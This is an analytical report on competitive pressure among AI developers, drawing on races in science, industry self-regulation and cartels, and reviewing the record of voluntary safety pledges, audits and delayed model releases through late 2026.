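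### Rushing to be first

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) tested the pressure to move early in *Preemption Games*, whereas the experiments described so far concern the choice between cooperating and cheating. Participants watched the value of an investment rise and fall at random and decided when to invest. When several people competed for the same investment, the first to invest got all of it. As theory predicts, competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested.

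That game is harsher than most markets, because the second mover gets nothing. Structural biology is a milder, real-world case. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, with standard measures of how well each model fits the data. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations than the teams that beat them. If citations were the whole prize, the first-mover share would be about 0.56, much less than the 0.7 in Qi's main example.

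Even this modest advantage seems to make scientists hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what researchers knew about each protein before they started to predict how many citations it would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Researchers also finished them about two and a half months sooner, or 11% of the typical 1.8 years, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

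Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins are simply harder to work out by looking at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many proteins as possible and rarely published papers about them. These groups took slightly longer over the most promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell much less than other researchers' did. The difference between the two kinds of researcher suggests that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened projects by a little over four months. Hill and Stein consider the quality estimate conservative because the mapping groups may have felt some competition too.

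A survey experiment across several sciences supports this explanation. Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers expected on a project. Those who expected a lot said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

This is good evidence that competition can make careful professionals cut corners, even when the runner-up still gets most of the credit. It is weaker evidence of how much AI developers rush, because protein researchers run thousands of small projects and often don't know who else is working on the same one, whereas AI developers know their rivals well. Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost billions of dollars since 1971. AI companies can also fix a faulty product after releasing it, but nobody could undo a catastrophe that way.

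The mapping groups slowed down without any pledge to their competitors, because their funders rewarded something other than being first. This fits Gan's finding that labs would race much less if speed didn't affect who won the prize.

### Industries that police themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member of its trade association had to adopt. In its early years, the programme had no independent audits and no real penalties.

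King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, the industry association's voluntary program, between 1987 and 1996. Companies that joined tended to pollute more to begin with, and then improved more slowly than those that stayed out. US law required plants to report their emissions and the government published the figures, so the slower progress was due not to poor observability but to how little members had to fear from the association if they fell short.

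In two later papers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) also found that the programme failed to cut pollution, but they estimated that member plants had far fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an accident badly damages the plant itself, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. AI developers may likewise take more care to avoid failures that would hurt their own business than to avoid harming other people.

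Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had well over a hundred members, so each could hope that nobody would notice its failings. With only a handful of AI developers, each one's failings are easier to notice. But an AI developer gains more by skimping on safety than a chemical company does, because doing so might win it the race.

The American nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators set up an inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each site about every two years. INPO keeps its reports confidential but has shared its grades with the industry's chief executives, so that those with poor results are embarrassed in front of their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

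Peer pressure had limits even here. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the government's nuclear regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its senior management, and the senior executives soon left. Nuclear plants became much more reliable over the following two decades, but government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so we can't credit INPO with all of the improvement.

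Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had two advantages that AI developers lack. They knew that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant, and most were regional monopolies that hardly competed with each other. A company that spent an extra month on repairs didn't lose customers to the plant in the next state. AI developers could copy INPO's inspections and shared grades, but they would still compete for the same customers, and no regulator can readily shut them down.

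### How cartels end

Price-fixing cartels come closer to a pledge between AI rivals, because their members compete directly and can't ask a court to enforce the agreement. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of cartels and found that the average cartel lasts about five years. Many collapse within a year, while some survive for decades. Cheating destroys some, but new competitors and changes in the market are often bigger problems. Cartels that last tend to have ways to monitor members and adjust the agreement when conditions change.

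These averages leave out undiscovered cartels, so they may be misleading. Five years is also a long time in AI. Developers that agreed to delay their next models would have to adapt the agreement to new techniques and new leaders within months, and the developer that had just taken the lead would have the least reason to accept new terms.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) examines convicted international cartels. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart, while those that had agreed in advance how members would compensate each other when sales departed from the plan were more likely to survive. Retaliation might be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble. Still, the finding counts against AI developers relying on the simple threat to race after any breach, and in favour of having a developer that releases early pay the one that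 waited. However, the payment would have to be very large to make up for losing the lead in AI, and an agreement between companies to delay their products would raise legal problems.

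## The record of pledges to test, report and publish safety rules

Since 2023, AI developers have agreed to four joint sets of safety promises, which gives them a record to compare with those of chemical companies and cartels. None commits them to slow down, although under the 2024 Seoul pledge each company would stop at a danger level it chooses.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main promises | Deadline |
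|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16, in three groups | Testing, security and openness | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and halt if a model's risks can't be kept within its limits | February 2025, for the framework |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, internal and outside checks, board oversight | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
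| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No official list | Ten general principles | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary safety pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The pledge contained eight promises, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on large social problems.

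Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the original wording, and answered each question for every company. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

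| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
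| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

(The paper lists Adobe at 37%, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50%.)

The average was 53%, with 69% for the July 2023 group and 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues doubt that the gap arose because the first group had longer to publish documents, since both groups had at least 15 months. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

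The scores also suggest that being a large developer mattered more than signing early. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the biggest developers, and these six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average for the later group. This is weak evidence because Inflection is only one company, and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in early 2024.

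The differences between promises are at least as large as those between companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
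| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Of the eight promises, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17% according to the paper's abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws. The highest, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 84%.

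### Conduct or disclosure?

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and still scored badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a developer may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, since the description could help a thief. A score of zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, that it kept the promise without saying so, or that the researchers missed a document deep in its website.

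The scores can also be too high, because when a pledge was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

A company could also score low on a pledge that did not apply to it. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only those more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it met those thresholds, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

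The companies' own answers give a similar picture. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the replies as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. However, companies have an obvious interest in giving favourable answers.

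Neither exercise shows that the pledge changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, describing what they did for each promise and what they would have done without it.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments had a deadline, unlike the White House ones. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next international AI summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Anyone could check whether each company had published a document by then.

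| Company | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | 2024, after the summit |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None, by METR's count of March 2025 |

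Ten of the sixteen met the deadline if we count xAI's draft. Three of those ten already had a framework when they signed, so those frameworks can't be credited to the pledge. Seven of the other thirteen published something in time. The cluster of publications in February 2025 suggests that the deadline affected when companies acted. The six that missed it faced no consequences that outsiders could see. Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also appear in METR's count.

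xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. That made the new promise specific, dated and easy to check, and xAI broke it. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching California's law, pointed out in May 2025 that the date had passed. The final version appeared on August 20, more than three months late.

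A company can publish a framework without keeping its more important promise from Seoul, to halt if it can't keep a model's risks below the limits it set. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts reviewed nine companies, found that several frameworks would be hard to act on. The reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, leaders could overrule the safety advisory group. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

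More than a year after the deadline, the institute found that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies had signed in Seoul. The institute made the same recommendation to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, so signing made no visible difference among these four companies. The five companies that did publish or update their frameworks were all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. The institute noted that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, which suggests that some apparent compliance with a voluntary pledge may be preparation for a law.

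### Models released without a report

The Seoul signatories also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and the White House signatories had promised reports on all significant new releases covered by their pledge. Neither text set a deadline for these reports. Three disputes in 2025 show how much freedom this gave developers over when to publish.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and made it free to use within days. It published the model's first safety report about three weeks after the release, and critics found the report thin. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it published reports when a model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and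 asking it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

If "release" has its ordinary meaning, Google published its report late. But the pledge didn't say when a report was due, so Google could deny breaking it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. The text of the July 2023 commitments gives this defence some support. They applied only to models that went beyond the existing frontier, and they left the company to judge whether its own model did.

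xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and described it as the most intelligent model in the world, with no safety report at all. Within days, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised xAI in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, answered that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't see the results until xAI published a report on August 20, six weeks after the release.

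Rivals quickly noticed that xAI had not published the report, though they would have had no way to tell if it had skipped tests. Their only response was to complain, and we don't know whether the complaints made xAI publish sooner.

### What the graders measure

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* covers far more than pledges, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each of the seven reviewers graded the companies in each area against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged the grades.

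In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where a B is worth 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition to seventh.

Companies did best on sharing information, the only one of the six areas in which nobody failed. They did worst on "existential safety", meaning their plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the results, the highest grade in this area is a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F.

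The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. The overall grade is only loosely tied to keeping promises, since Anthropic still came first and DeepSeek could fail without having signed any of the joint pledges.

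Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports several reasons to read the grades with care. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and which safeguards to add. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is a risk. Mistral has a fair point about who should be responsible for safeguards in use, but this doesn't explain why it had no full framework.

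The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Like the White House study, its index favours companies that disclose more. The institute relied mostly on public material and surveyed companies to fill the gaps. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, and three of those four failed. They may have good practices, as well as bad ones, that they didn't disclose. Five companies did reply, which Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, takes as a sign that companies care about their grades, since hardly any took part at first.

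Testing the models directly avoids relying on what companies disclose. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that, according to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around its refusals. A developer can't improve its score by writing a better policy. But the index covers only one kind of danger, and it can't show whether a company tested its model before release, secured the weights or kept any other promise about its own conduct.

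### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed in recent reports as SpaceX, its parent company) signed the Accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed pledges in 2023, did not sign the Accord. Its four commitments, described earlier, cover internal controls, internal and outside checks, and board oversight.

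Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard the industry could apply to itself, but noted that it left other questions open.

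At first the Accord had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table is our own assessment.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
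| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The whole document, if the announcement is public |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the company says it met |

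The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but its requirements are modest. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and give it almost nothing to examine, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committee's meeting is only an aim, so a company that tried and failed to arrange one would still have met its commitment. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

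Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Companies that want to avoid a stricter law may therefore have a reason to meet the deadlines, but they would be complying because of the threat of regulation, not because rivals were holding each other to a promise.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Dumfries House Principles appeared on December 4. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes their themes, which include prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The foundation, which ran the discussions, says the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

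It isn't clear who has promised anything. The foundation says that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies took part, but its announcement doesn't list any signatories. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls several of these companies signatories to ten principles.

At the launch, George Osborne of OpenAI said that AI companies have a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, he was describing pacing, but neither his statement nor a principle of prudence gives rivals anything to measure, so as pledges they are not binding. The principles might still help by changing what executives expect of each other, or by giving critics words to quote back at them.

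### Which promises do companies keep?

The record is consistent with the idea that companies keep specific, dated and visible promises more often than vague or hidden ones, but does not establish it.

| Promise | Specific | Dated | Visible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Fairly | No | Yes | All 16 companies did, though some reports on later models came late |
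| Publish a framework (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 of 16 on time, counting a draft |
| Publish a final framework within three months (xAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over three months late |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Partly | No | No | 5 of 16 showed any evidence |
| Empower safety teams (2023) | No | No | Barely | 2 of 16 showed evidence |
| Halt at a danger level (Seoul) | Each company decides | No | Barely | Unknown |

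A deadline clearly helps outsiders establish that a company has broken its pledge. Nobody could dispute that xAI's framework was late, whereas Google could argue about the meaning of "release" and OpenAI about the meaning of "frontier". It's less clear that deadlines make companies keep their pledges. Six of the sixteen Seoul signatories missed the deadline, although the largest American developers all met it.

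For hidden promises, we can't compare the rates at all, because the White House study scored silence and failure alike.

The promises that companies most often kept were also little burden to them. A framework takes some staff a few months to write, and a report on a model's abilities also serves as advertising. Keeping a pledge to pause could have lost a company its lead, and four developers had weakened theirs by the middle of 2026, even though those pledges were public and rivals could read every change. The models in the earlier sections would lead us to expect this. None of the four joint pledges has been specific, dated, visible and burdensome all at once, so we can't say whether visibility or a light burden explains the better results.

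The sample is also small, since the same few companies appear in every pledge and the only joint deadline that has passed is the one set in Seoul. Laws were changing at the same time. Better evidence would have to come from someone who could look inside several companies and record which promises each had kept. The auditors that the six signatories have agreed to hire could do that, but none of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

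## The record of delayed and withheld releases

None of the joint pledges commits developers to slow down, but several developers have individually held models back. Their delays give some idea of how rivals respond when one company waits.

### GPT-2, Claude and the 2023 pause letter

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

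Anyone could see that OpenAI was withholding the model, and the company lost little by waiting because it had no products to sell. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size version, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also tried to copy the model, decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He had no business to lose by waiting, unlike OpenAI's competitors today.

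Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and quickly gained a large lead in users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Few people outside Anthropic had known about its delay, so OpenAI could hardly have matched it.

Also in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer agreed to pause. Google was training its Gemini model during those six months. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, set up an AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

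OpenAI's response shows how hard it can be to recognise a pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the letter but said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. For a while, OpenAI may have been doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about today's dangers from the weaker models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. If he is right, developers have the most reason to slow down when their models are most valuable. In the repeated-release example, firms also had the most to gain from cheating when a generation was unusually valuable.

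### Models for selected users

In 2026, Anthropic gave early access to a model it considered too dangerous for general release only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In June, Amodei described Claude Mythos Preview as perhaps the clearest example of the risks that AI had come to pose.

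This was the kind of head start for defenders that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommends. It lasted about four months, and Amodei later said that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If that was when a rival caught up, Anthropic had led in this skill for about eight months and kept the model off general sale for half of that time. Other developers may have caught up sooner.

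The Mythos delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would wait in a close race, because Anthropic said it was several months ahead. Outsiders could see that the model wasn't on general sale, but they had to rely on Anthropic to know how early it could have gone on sale.

OpenAI's delay in August was more clearly connected to an earlier promise. The company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of the framework calls for halting further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

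OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, also gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for caution, and described work on securing the company's research environments, monitoring its models' written reasoning and improving their alignment. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the slowdown can't have delayed the first model by much more than three months.

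Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which was available only to selected users when it took first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index on October 28. Three weeks later, two rival models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. But a restricted release isn't necessarily a safety measure, because companies also limit access when they are short of computing power or want to try a product out with a few customers first.

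### Four calls to slow down in nine hours

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that developers might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, 2026). Three days later, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. The times and statements below are from Berkowitz, and the last column also draws on Amodei's essay and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

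| Time (US Eastern) | Leader | Statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Developers must improve their models more slowly | Host embedded evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | Host embedded evaluators, and not go public in 2026 |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's direction is correct, but the details need work | None |

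None of the four committed his company to a slower pace that day. Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The third was an international agreement. He warned against slowing down by more than America's lead over China.

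Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. His most specific promise, not to go public in 2026, is easy to check. He argued that OpenAI could do its remaining safety work better as a private company, but staying private doesn't oblige it to build models more slowly.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies.

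Sacks was right to ask for action, since a developer can endorse a slower pace without slowing down. But a developer that failed his test might still be sincere, because in an assurance game it might refuse to slow down alone yet willingly keep a joint agreement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after a security failure. Its leaders later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In a Russian business news report, BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, experts doubted that OpenAI was willing to give up time to its competitors and thought the decision might be partly publicity.

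In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures. The company said it would publish concrete proposals soon.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced in the second part of his essay on pacing that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had planned to start in November. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

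Amodei's essay describes three separate delays. Some news reports described them as a six-week delay to a release, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), which quotes the essay at length. The last column of the table is our own reading.

| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining its next model | January 2027 or later | Theft of the model, and bad aims in it |
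| General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse are good enough | Misuse by customers |
| Full use of a frontier model inside the company | It had done more testing and strengthened its controls | Harm caused by the model before release |

Delaying training can help with all three dangers if the company uses the time for safety work. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

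Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for safety was worth more than six weeks. But the rise could also have come from rumours that weekend, reported by Nolan, of a breakthrough by Anthropic in breaking encryption. If the market does reward delays, they become easier to sustain but weaker evidence of sincerity, because a less careful company would have the same reason to announce one.

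### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. He hopes to prevent a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one. But BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He presents the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

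To see how much the length of the wait matters, suppose a developer takes 60 days to build each new model and can do no useful work on the next one while waiting.

| Wait | Time per model | Reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | None |
| 14 days | 74 days | 19% |
| 60 days | 120 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 150 days | 60% |

In practice the reductions would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. A developer that took longer to build each model would also lose a smaller share of its speed.

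We would expect the gap between 14 days and 90 if a company would accept a longer delay only when its rivals must accept it too. The gap suggests that Anthropic's voluntary rule will slow AI much less than the law Amodei wants, though it doesn't show that he is insincere about the longer period.

The 14-day rule is unusually specific, but rivals can't see whether Anthropic follows it. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier. An embedded evaluator could check when researchers first used a new model, but would need a clear definition of the research the rule covers.

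### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

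They suggested measuring capability by "perplexity", a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores.

One advantage of perplexity for rivals who want to check on each other is that a developer can publish the score without revealing how it built the model. But to compare scores, developers would need to use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. A limit on perplexity alone would also miss some gains, because a company could use later training or better tools to improve a model's ability to act on its own without improving its perplexity.

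OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Without a limit or a way of checking, rivals can't yet tell what would break the commitment.

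OpenAI and Anthropic had now each described a costly delay and asked for shared rules. But OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November had separate causes, and neither company presented its delay as a response to the other's. As of December 5, it was too early to tell whether a rival would match Anthropic's delay.

### Releases after the calls

The leading developers kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. The release dates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and from Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

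| Date in 2026 | Statement or delay | Release |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | OpenAI's chief scientist says developers may need to slow down | |
| September 12 | Leaders of four developers endorse a slower pace | |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses some training and testing | |
| October 28 | | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads an index, open only to selected users |
| November 9 | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
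| By November 17 | | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| November 18 | | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces its training delay and 14-day wait, and OpenAI's leaders propose limits | |

Within ten weeks of the September calls, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models. Google released four in the seven weeks to November 18, after Hassabis had called Amodei's direction correct. The release dates alone don't prove that these statements were insincere.

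The main difficulty is timing, because developers train and test a model for months before releasing it. The models released in November were probably well under way by September 12. If the developers did slow their research in September, the effect might not show in their releases until 2027.

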